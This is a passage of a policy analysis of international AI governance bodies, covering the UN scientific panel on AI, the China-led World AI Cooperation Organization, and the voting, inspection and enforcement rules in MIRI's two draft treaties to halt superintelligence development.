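Later work treats certification as one option among several. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which includes expert case studies of ICAO and the FATF, argues that governments should ask which functions AI requires rather than which existing body to copy. It also observes that formal treaties were easier to agree when ICAO began, at the end of the Second World War. This favours the FATF half of the proposal, since the FATF has no founding treaty and a small group of governments could likewise start certifying each other without one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which cites the proposal, treats verifying claims about AI systems as an unsolved technical problem. Auditors would face this problem too, since they can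 judge a regulator's work only if somebody can check what companies have told the regulator.

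## AI bodies that already exist: the UN scientific panel and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise research on AI once a year. China and 28 other states signed the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. WAICO is an organisation of states based in Shanghai, and China was still setting it up in November 2026. Neither body has an announced power to inspect a developer or to find a state in breach of its obligations. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members and is not among WAICO's known signatories.

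### How the UN chose 40 experts

Governments agreed to create the Panel in September 2024, as part of a UN agreement on technology called the Global Digital Compact, and settled the details eleven months later. Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, sets out how the UN picks the members:

1. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.
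2. The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40 people, chosen for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and genders, with due consideration for governments' own nominees.
3. The General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The nationality limit means that members come from at least 20 countries, and that Americans and Chinese can each hold only 5 per cent of the seats, although most of the leading developers work in those two countries. By contrast, the IAEA reserves seats for the states most advanced in its field. The limits do the Panel little harm, because its members do not examine anybody's models and can consult outside experts informally. They would hamper an inspectorate much more, since so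 much of the relevant experience is in a few companies.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN scientific panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The General Assembly appointed the 40 people on Secretary-General António Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2, for a term from February 2026 to February 2029. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

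The Assembly had 40 names for 40 seats, so it could only accept or reject the whole list, much as the World Health Assembly could once only accept or reject a single nominee to head the WHO. Ukraine supported the Panel but worried that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest, and it could not vote against that person alone. The resolution requires Panel members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it has no rule on who decides whether a conflict is serious and no procedure for removing a member.

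A longer list would have given the Assembly a real choice, but regional groups would probably have traded votes, and the scientific panel might have ended up with several economists and no chip experts. A better remedy for Ukraine's complaint would be an independent ethics panel that checks the disclosures before the Assembly votes.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote and called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This is a weak objection to the Panel's powers, since the Panel can't tell any government or company what to do. A government that fears a future UN regulator has a better argument, because the Assembly can revisit the Panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027. The Russian version of the resolution refers to expanding those terms, while CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and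 Global Dialogue*, an English account, refers only to continuing them.

### What the Panel may and may not do

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Beyond this, they have no formal authority over the members. The members can form working groups as needed.

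The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could report, for example, that a certain kind of model makes cyberattacks easier, but not recommend that governments ban it. The report draws on existing research. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand documents from a company or a government, so if a developer kept an alarming test result to itself, the Panel would probably never learn of it.

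At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Resolution 79/325 includes no such step for the AI Panel, so no government can water down its conclusions before it publishes them. But governments can more easily ignore a report they never approved. Because AI changes so fast, speed and candour probably matter more than government endorsement.

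A lack of money could limit the Panel more than its mandate does. The Secretary-General must staff the Panel from existing UN resources. Governments, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily, for instance by paying travel costs for people from developing countries. Companies can therefore help fund the Panel that assesses their products, although the UN must make all voluntary contributions public.

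The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups. It lasts no more than two days and takes place alongside other UN events, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Dialogue can discuss topics such as safety, human rights and open-source models, but it cannot adopt rules.

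The Dialogue's founders considered giving it more to do. According to CADE, a June 2025 draft envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious over several rounds of talks. A July draft replaced the resolution with negotiations on a declaration. The final text, which came within about two months of the June draft, only requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments on "common understandings" and pass the results on to a review of the Global Digital Compact.

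Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. The July draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) confined both to "the non-military domain", and the Assembly kept this limit. Many models have both civilian and military uses, so the Panel will often have to describe a capability without discussing its military uses.

### The Security Council's part in choosing the Secretary-General

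The Secretary-General draws up the list of Panel members, so the states that control who becomes Secretary-General have some indirect influence over the Panel. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which requires nine votes and no veto. The Council has long recommended only one candidate. The Charter has no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General.

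The public part of the contest resembles WHO's. Governments nominate candidates, who publish a vision statement, a CV and details of their campaign funding, then answer questions in webcast sessions, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. By November 2026, governments had nominated eleven people to succeed Guterres, and three had withdrawn. Three of the remaining eight entered the race only after the Council had begun voting in July, according to the dates in Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on*.

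The Council holds informal ballots, called straw polls, before any formal vote. Each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The Council counts the permanent members' ballots separately, so a candidate can learn how many vetoes to expect but not who would cast them. The results are confidential but usually leak. The figures below for the poll reported on 20 November come from the Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026). Those for 30 November come from Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*, which credits the news site PassBlue.

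| Candidate | Ninth poll: for and against | Permanent members against | Tenth poll: for and against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 10–4 | 2 | 11–4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 7–6 | 3 | 8–5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 6–6 | Not reported | 8–7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 8–6 | 3 | 7–8 | 3 |

Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gives the same result for Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body. Her 11 votes out of 15 would meet the two-thirds majority the IAEA requires to choose its head. In the Security Council, she cannot win unless both permanent members that oppose her drop their opposition. Nusseibeh had fewer votes but was arguably closer to winning, because she needed one more supporter and had one permanent member left to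 persuade.

Support for Grossi, the head of the IAEA, fell from nine members in the poll of 5 November to seven by the end of the month, when three permanent members opposed him. Because the ballots are secret, nobody outside the Council can tell whether his reports on Iran contributed to the drop.

Several customs also affect the choice, though none binds the Council. The National's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026) lists rotation among regions, pressure to choose the first woman, and the exclusion of citizens of the five permanent members. In October an American envoy dismissed rotation and gender as "political traditions". The next month the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said Washington would welcome somebody from Latin America, whose turn it is by custom. Governments seem to cite a custom when it favours candidates they could accept anyway.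 Unlike the customs, the veto is a legal rule, which an analyst at the International Crisis Group called "inconvenient but undisputed".

By early December the Council had not recommended anyone to succeed Guterres, whose term was due to end on 31 December. It had held ten straw polls, matching the record set in 1996; Guterres had needed six in 2016. After the ninth poll, Waltz called on candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*).

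The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree on a Secretary-General (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). According to a Reuters report relayed in Báo Gia Lai's *Cuộc đua Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc bế tắc*, the options included extending Guterres's term temporarily or appointing another official as acting head. Both had procedural problems and lacked general support. Waltz has spoken of "caretaker or interim options". There is a precedent from 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie and the General Assembly extended his first term without the Council's recommendation. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, and he resigned two years later.

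A new organisation could avoid this problem with one sentence in its treaty naming the official who takes over if a term ends without a successor. It would help to exclude the outgoing head and all candidates from this interim role, since they would gain from a deadlock. WHO's falling threshold also makes a deadlock less likely, but only because no WHO member has a veto.

The Panel members' terms end in February 2029. If the General Assembly keeps the Panel going, the next Secretary-General will probably write the next list of nominees, so the Council's choice of Secretary-General will matter to the Panel. The United States lost the vote on the first list by 117 to 2, but it can veto any candidate for Secretary-General. There is no sign so far that AI has influenced its choice of candidate. Waltz's reported remarks concern the UN's record on ending conflicts and the growth of its budget.

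Ivonne Baki, a candidate with little support, has proposed that the next Secretary-General serve a single five-year term, so that they can make hard decisions without worrying about re-election. This would reduce the permanent members' power over a sitting Secretary-General, though not over who is chosen in the first place. A single term would also suit the head of an AI agency, who might otherwise have to report on the same governments that decide whether they get a second term.

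### WAICO's founding members

The Chinese government proposed WAICO in July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists all of them.

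Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They brought the number of signatories to 37. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38 but did not name the latest, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The 37 include no member of the European Union or the G7, and neither India nor South Korea.

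A signature usually commits a state only to consider joining, and ratification or acceptance then binds it to the treaty. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, and the spokesman said that China was the first to do so. Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The figure of 38 founding members is therefore a poor guide to how many states have taken on obligations.

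It is also unclear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that it takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the two dates may have been confused. The official announcements do not give the number of ratifications the treaty requires, which would settle the matter.

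Supporters present WAICO mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Xi Jinping said it answered a call from the Global South. Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. This is a fair case for a body that shares technology and training, which many of the signatories need. But it doesn't make WAICO a plausible overseer of the most advanced systems, because American companies build many of them and the United States is not a member.

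### What official statements reveal about WAICO's rules

In June 2026, a month before the signing, the mapping study *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* found that the new body's decision rules were unspecified. The founders have since agreed on a treaty, which presumably contains such rules. However, the governments' public statements describe the body's aims and functions but not how it will make decisions.

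| Question | What official statements establish |
|---|---|
| Legal status | An independent organisation of states that follows the purposes of the UN Charter |
| Headquarters | Shanghai |
| Functions | Aligning technical standards, making AI systems work together, encouraging open-source development |
| Scope | Civilian uses only, according to Kazakhstan |
| Where states send notice of acceptance | The Chinese government |
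| Assembly and board | Not described |
| Voting rules | Not described |
| Appointment and removal of the head | Not described |
| Compliance review | Not described |

A Russian government statement in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* describes the organization's functions. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that the organization is limited to civilian uses of AI and that Kazakhstan invited public comments on the agreement until 15 July, the day before the signing. Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, but Klerk.ru's summary does not cover the organization's organs or voting. The Beijing Daily published China's ratification decision, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), as a single sentence without the treaty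 text.

Some of WAICO's working arrangements may still be undecided. After the signing, Russia's foreign ministry promised to help improve "the mechanisms" by which WAICO functions so that they reflect all members' interests, according to Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по ИИ*. Founding treaties often leave details such as the rules of procedure to the first meeting of the members. In November the Chinese spokesman was still talking about getting the organisation started.

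The missing rules will determine how much control China has. With one vote per state and a two-thirds majority of all 38 members, a proposal would need 26 votes and any 13 states could block it, so China would need allies. Under consensus, China could block any proposal, but so could every other member, including small states such as Dominica. If votes depended on financial contributions, as at the IMF, China might start with as large a share of the votes as the United States had in the early Intelsat.

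China will have some advantages whatever the voting rules are, because it proposed the organisation, hosts the headquarters and will probably pay much of the early cost. The United States had similar advantages at Intelsat until an international staff took over from Comsat. China also collects the other states' notices of acceptance, but this is a clerical task that gives it no power over them. A rule that kept WAICO's top post from going automatically to a Chinese official would reassure its smaller members.

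### Neither body can review compliance

The Panel can help a little with establishing facts, the first step of compliance review. It cannot judge whether a state has broken a rule or decide on a response. Official statements about WAICO mention no role for it in any of these three steps, although the treaty may give it one.

| Step | UN Panel | Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish what a state did | Can summarise existing research, with no right to data or access | Can discuss information that participants volunteer | No power announced |
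| Judge whether it breached its obligations | None; reports must be non-prescriptive | None; the co-chairs write a summary | No power announced |
| Decide the response | None | None | No power announced |

The Panel studies AI in general, and the resolution does not give it the task of examining particular countries. A report might still embarrass a government, for example by citing published evidence that its regulator had ignored a known danger. The Panel's position is weaker than WHO's during an outbreak, since WHO can at least ask the government concerned for confirmation.

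The second step is impossible because Resolution 79/325 places no duties on states that develop AI, so they have nothing to breach. Even a panel with inspectors could only report what it had found. WAICO intends to align its members' technical standards, so it might eventually have something to measure them against. If it adopted a common standard for testing models, it could ask members to report on how well they applied it.

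ICAO developed in roughly this way, but it did not make safety audits compulsory until 55 years after its founding treaty. Its members had a strong reason to accept audits, since each country's passengers fly on other countries' aircraft. WAICO's members may see less reason to let one another audit their AI developers. Russia and China have both objected to intrusive findings at the IAEA and the OPCW.

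The General Assembly could strengthen the Panel sooner, when it reviews the Panel's terms in its 2027–28 session. It could ask the Panel's members to study serious accidents, or invite governments to share their safety test results. It could not make governments comply, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations to states. A binding right to enter a data centre or see a company's test results would need a treaty, which is why scientists who want verification have called for a new agency.

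## Two draft treaties on superintelligence: an elected council and a council of vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted two treaties that would send international inspectors into data centres. Both aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. The September 2025 draft has an assembly of all member states and a council of fifteen with no vetoes. The November 2025 draft has no assembly, and its council starts with two members, the United States and China, each of which can block the other.

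The September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The draft's writers admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and call many of their numbers guesses. Before the book came out, Aaron Scher of MIRI said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that the proposal was a work in progress and might change. By November, Scher and three colleagues had written *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which replaced most of the September draft's voting rules.

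### What both drafts would ban

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so both drafts limit the computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform).

| Size of training run | Rule in both drafts |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
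| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train another of that size.

Governments would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hobbyist would be very unlikely to break the ban by accident. Both drafts also restrict research that would reduce the computation needed for training, because otherwise a dangerous model might eventually be trained within the limit.

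The two drafts differ on which governments would adjust these limits as the technology changed, approve inspections and decide whether a state had cheated.

### The September draft's agency

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Each member state would have one vote in the Conference, which would meet at least once a year. The Conference would set overall policy, adopt the budget, elect ten members of the Council and consider breaches that the Council reported to it.

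The Council would have fifteen members. The UN Security Council's five permanent members would also have permanent seats on this Council, but without a veto. The other ten would serve two-year terms, with five elected each year. The draft provides for a fair geographic spread and leaves the details to an annex.

These permanent seats reflect the outcome of the Second World War more than any state's importance to AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make essential chip equipment and memory, would have to win elections to sit on the Council. Reserving seats for the states most advanced in AI, on the IAEA's model, would suit the agency's work better, even though those states would be hard to rank.

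The Conference's power over the Council is unclear. The draft requires a majority of members to attend but does not specify how many votes the Conference needs to take a decision. It also leaves open whether the Conference can overrule the Council or take up a breach that the Council has decided not to report. If it cannot, the full membership has no way to act against a state that wins in the Council. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, the Conference has repeatedly acted after the Council failed to.

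### How ten elected members could outvote the permanent five

The Council would appoint the agency's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them at any time. Appointment and recall would each require a two-thirds majority, and a challenge inspection would require a simple majority.

If all fifteen members vote, approving an inspection takes eight votes, and appointing or recalling the head takes ten. The ten elected members could therefore send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre, or dismiss the head, even if all five permanent members voted against it. The permanent members would need three elected allies to defeat an inspection, but only one to block the appointment or recall of the head.

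To replace the head against the permanent members' wishes, all ten elected members would have to attend and agree. If one stayed away, the others would have nine of fourteen votes, or 64 per cent, which is short of two-thirds. Eight of the ten would be enough for an inspection.

The number of votes a decision needs is less certain when some members are absent. The Council can do business with two-thirds of its members, or ten, but the draft in If Anyone Builds It doesn't say clearly whether a majority means a majority of all members, of those attending or of those voting. Article III requires only "a majority" for an inspection, without saying of whom. Article X requires a majority "of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes whatever the attendance. The vote on the head requires a two-thirds majority, but the draft doesn't say of whom. It uses the phrase "present and voting" only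 for technical changes.

| Members attending | Whose votes count | Yes votes for an inspection | Yes votes to appoint or recall the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, all voting | All members | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | All 15 members | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | Members attending | 6 | 7 |
| 10, with four abstaining | Members voting | 4 | 4 |

With ten members present, the article could require either all ten or only four of them to agree on a new head. A Director-General dismissed by four votes to two, or by seven to three, would have a good argument that the decision was invalid.

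Poor attendance could also help the permanent members. If all five attend with only five elected members, and the voting threshold is based on the number of members attending, an inspection would need six votes. The permanent members could then block it together without support from any elected member.

They could also use the quorum, since six states can stop all business by staying away and leaving only nine, too few for a quorum. A boycott would be easier than voting down an inspection, which takes eight states when everyone attends. Requiring eight yes votes for an inspection, with no quorum, would solve both problems, because staying away would then have the same effect as voting no.

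The draft's voting rules for loosening the training limits are also inconsistent. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to exempt one kind of project, such as a large medical model, from the ban, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone if the Director-General proposes it. Eight states would be too few to grant a single exemption but could adopt this much more dangerous change.

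### An emergency change to the training limit

Suppose somebody discovers a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computing. A model that was safely out of reach under a limit of 10²⁴ operations might now be within it. Under the September draft, the agency could respond as follows:

1. The Director-General cuts the limit to 10²³ immediately, without a vote, on the grounds that waiting would create a security risk.
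2. The new limit applies to every member for thirty days.
3. The Council looks for consensus, with the Director-General's help. If it has not found any after 24 hours, it votes.
4. If a majority of members present and voting approve, the new limit stays. Otherwise it lapses after thirty days and the old one returns.

If all fifteen members voted, eight votes would be enough to keep a limit that bound every member state. If ten attended and four of them abstained, four votes could keep it, and a tie would end the limit.

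The head of the WHO can also declare an emergency without a vote, but governments may ignore the resulting recommendations. The Director-General in this draft could make a company's training run illegal overnight. States might accept this power because each change expires after thirty days, but the draft does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31. It also does not specify when the 24 hours begin, or whether a vote against the change would end it early. A treaty could settle this by requiring the Council to vote within a week and forbidding a repeat without new evidence.

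The power is meant for sudden discoveries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the requirement falls by only about 9 per cent in thirty days, so the Council could deal with ordinary progress at its regular meetings. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. Another discovery like that would make a month's delay much more dangerous.

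### The November draft's Coalition

The November draft calls its member states the Coalition. It creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, tests models and maintains the rules on research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council will consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

The Council makes decisions it initiates by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. An ordinary technical change therefore takes effect unless the United States or China objects. In the September draft, a majority of the Council must first approve such a change.

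| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | All members, with one vote each | None |
| Council | Five permanent and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointment and recall of the head | Two-thirds | Consensus |
| Ordinary technical changes | Majority | Take effect unless a Council member vetoes them |
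| Emergency changes | Thirty days, then a majority to continue | Thirty days, then consensus to continue |
| Treaty amendments | Any member state can block them | Only Council members can block them |
| Who pays | All members | Council members |

The emergency procedure works the same way at first. The Director-General can lower the training limit at once, but the new limit lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it, so either member could end it by doing nothing. Either could perhaps also cancel the change on the first day, since each member's veto covers all the technical body's decisions and the draft makes no clear exception for emergencies.

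Other member states have very little say. The Council may invite them to its debates and show them sensitive information. They can also suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but none of this gives them a vote. The United States and China could amend the treaty without the consent of the other states bound by it. In return, the other members would not have to contribute to the regular budget.

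They would also need permission from both powers to train a medium-sized model. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. A French company would therefore have to let American and Chinese officials examine its code and training data, and either government could refuse permission. In the September draft, the agency's own staff review such runs and keep the details confidential unless they find a breach. If the staff neither respond nor ask for more time within thirty days, the company may go ahead.

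The Council could admit more members, but each new member would have a veto. Suppose each member would support nine proposals out of ten and decided independently. A council of two would pass 81 per cent of proposals, a council of five 59 per cent and a council of fifteen 21 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but consensus works best in a very small council.

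The November draft says its Council copies the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear treaty. The comparison is poor because that board belongs to the IAEA, has 35 members and can find a state in breach by majority vote. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which the draft also cites, are better precedents because each country checked the other and neither side could outvote the other.

Taiwan is a problem for either structure. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would hardly accept it as a member state. The November draft suggests copying the agreement among Taiwan, the IAEA and the United States that lets the agency inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities. A similar agreement would put inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories without settling its legal status.

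### Whether one member could protect a failing head

In the November draft, the Council appoints the head of the technical body for four years, renewable once, and can recall the head early. The draft has no special voting rule for either decision, so both presumably need consensus, which would let the United States or China block any candidate. If the two failed to agree, the post would stay empty, and the draft has no provision for an acting head.

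One member could also protect a Director-General who was doing the job badly. If the United States wanted a recall and China refused, the Director-General would stay, but probably not beyond the current term, because a second term would need American agreement.

The United States could veto the Director-General's decisions in the meantime, but it could not use the veto to make the Director-General act. If the Director-General ignored evidence of a secret Chinese data centre, there would be no decision to veto. The United States would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it knew with the US government. Other members would depend much more on the Director-General's competence and could do nothing if the Director-General failed to act.

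The September draft makes it slightly harder to protect a failing head. Blocking a recall would take six of the fifteen votes, so three or four would not be enough, but the permanent members voting together would need only one ally.

Neither draft requires the Council to give reasons for a recall or hold a hearing, so a head would have as little formal protection as José Bustani had at the OPCW. Oddly, the November draft protects the head from recall as long as either power supports them, but offers no protection if both want them removed. Under a fairer rule, an independent panel would investigate complaints of misconduct or neglect, and either Council member could then dismiss a head whom the panel had found at fault.

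### One suspected breach under both drafts

Suppose a whistleblower tells Japan that an American company is using an undeclared data centre to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. The American government denies it. Japan is a party to the treaty but has no seat on the Council.

Under both drafts, Japan first notifies the United States, the Director-General and the Council. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Both drafts also protect the whistleblower from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would forbid the disclosure and require member states to offer asylum.

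If the explanation does not satisfy Japan, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Under the September draft, the Council needs eight votes to approve it if everyone attends. The United States may vote on its own case, since the draft does not require it to abstain, but it needs seven other states to stop the inspection. Under the November draft, the United States can stop the inspection by objecting alone.

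Once an inspection was approved, the United States would have to admit the team within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both Japan and the United States would have to approve the inspectors. The staff would list acceptable inspectors in advance, which should make it harder for a suspected state to stall by rejecting names. A country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.

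The commentary on the November draft describes these inspections as modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both drafts keep the Convention's short notice, but an inspection goes ahead only if the Council approves it, whereas under the Convention it starts automatically.

If the inspectors get in and find the model, the second step should be fairly easy. Both drafts treat any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so Japan would not have to prove what the company intended. The Council could demand more monitoring, make the United States give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. A majority could approve these measures under the September draft, but the United States could again block them under the November draft.

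| Decision | September draft | November draft, United States suspected | November draft, Japan suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site | Majority of the Council | United States can block | United States and China decide |
| Find a breach | Majority of the Council | United States can block | United States and China decide |
| Order a response | Majority of the Council | United States can block | United States and China decide |
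| Act without the Council | Any member with credible evidence | Any member with credible evidence | Any member with credible evidence |

The November procedure would therefore be powerful against Japan but nearly useless against the United States or China. MIRI says the Council could act as a "neutral arbitrator", and it would be neutral in a dispute between Japan and South Korea. But the most important disputes would probably be between the United States and China, and the Council would have no other members to judge them.

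The draft offers China a partial substitute for winning votes. China could use its satellites and spies, and the United States would have promised not to interfere with them. It would also receive all the technical body's records, unfiltered. If an American company had declared the site, Chinese inspectors could already be there. China might therefore learn that the United States was cheating, even though it could never obtain an official finding.

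### When states may use force

Under Article XII of each draft, a member with "credible evidence" that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence may act against it alone. The permitted "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The member is supposed to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, unless the matter is urgent. It must limit the damage to civilians, publicly explain what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has gone.

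A member does not need the Council's permission before attacking somebody for supposedly breaking the training limits. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and can respond if it finds the attack unnecessary or excessive. A majority could condemn an American strike under the September draft, but the United States could veto that finding under the November draft. The veto would also protect the United States if it broke the limits itself.

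The drafters hoped that deadlines of hours and days would persuade governments to wait for the Council before using force. Governments are much more likely to wait when fifteen members vote than when two countries can each veto a decision. If China asked for an inspection and the United States vetoed it, there would be no ruling to wait for. China would have to accept the risk or act on its own evidence, which could be wrong.

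The legal basis for such a strike is also doubtful. Both drafts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. Member states could agree among themselves how to treat a strike, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had never joined.

Members would even have to promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. In Japan's case, the United States would in effect agree to let somebody bomb an American data centre. No government seems likely to keep that promise, and Japan seems unlikely to test it. Article XII is more believable as a threat against a small country outside the treaty.

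The commentary on the November draft mentions some alternatives that would depend less on force. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries. The draft does not require any of these measures, but they would probably restrain the two powers more than a council vote or a threat of bombing.

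Leaving the treaty would not free a state from Article XII. Both drafts would require it to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it left. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to break this rule, so the notice period is mainly useful as an early warning.

### Why MIRI replaced votes with vetoes

The main argument for the November structure is that the United States and China are more likely to accept it. The two countries lead the field, and no treaty could work without both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let ten elected states send inspectors into its most sensitive data centres, as the September draft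 would allow.

Scher and his colleagues also argue that a smaller council can change the rules faster. They want a central body to do only what it must, while the United States and China monitor each other with their existing intelligence agencies, so that neither has to trust an international staff to find a secret project. Being able to do their own monitoring probably matters more to those two governments than any voting rule.

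The argument that consensus makes the agreement harder to weaken is only half right, because a veto can also block changes needed to keep the agreement effective. Neither government could raise the training limit without the other's agreement, whatever its companies wanted. But a limit of 10²⁴ operations allows more capable models every year if training methods keep improving. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit two years from now would achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ operations achieve today. The research restrictions are supposed to prevent this. If they failed, the Coalition would have to lower the limit, and a single veto could stop it from doing so.

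A compromise could keep the veto for changes that relax the rules and drop it for those that tighten them. The Director-General could lower the limit, and it would stay there until both Council members agreed to raise it. The veto would then guard against the outcome the treaty is meant to prevent. Governments would want protection against an overcautious Director-General, perhaps by requiring a panel of technical experts to confirm any reduction.

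MIRI does not expect governments to adopt either structure soon. The November paper concedes that the political will does not yet exist, and MIRI proposes reaching an agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking the chips in their own countries. They would then open secure lines of communication and warn each other about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to verify them. The early stages would not need a council, and they would show whether the two governments could agree on smaller measures before attempting a full treaty.

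### Criticism of a long halt

Several AI safety researchers have criticised the November draft in online discussions, mostly for what it would ban rather than for its voting rules. They would rather let AI advance slowly under supervision, because more capable models could help researchers learn how to make AI safe. They also argue that banning much AI research would slow the work needed to end the halt.

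Scher and his colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI can solve this problem for us, and that models capable enough to help might already be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement depends largely on how capable researchers can make AI before they lose control of it. Both drafts leave some room for the critics' approach because they allow exemptions for safety evaluations. A council that sided with the critics could make those exemptions broad, but under the November draft, a single veto could keep them narrow.

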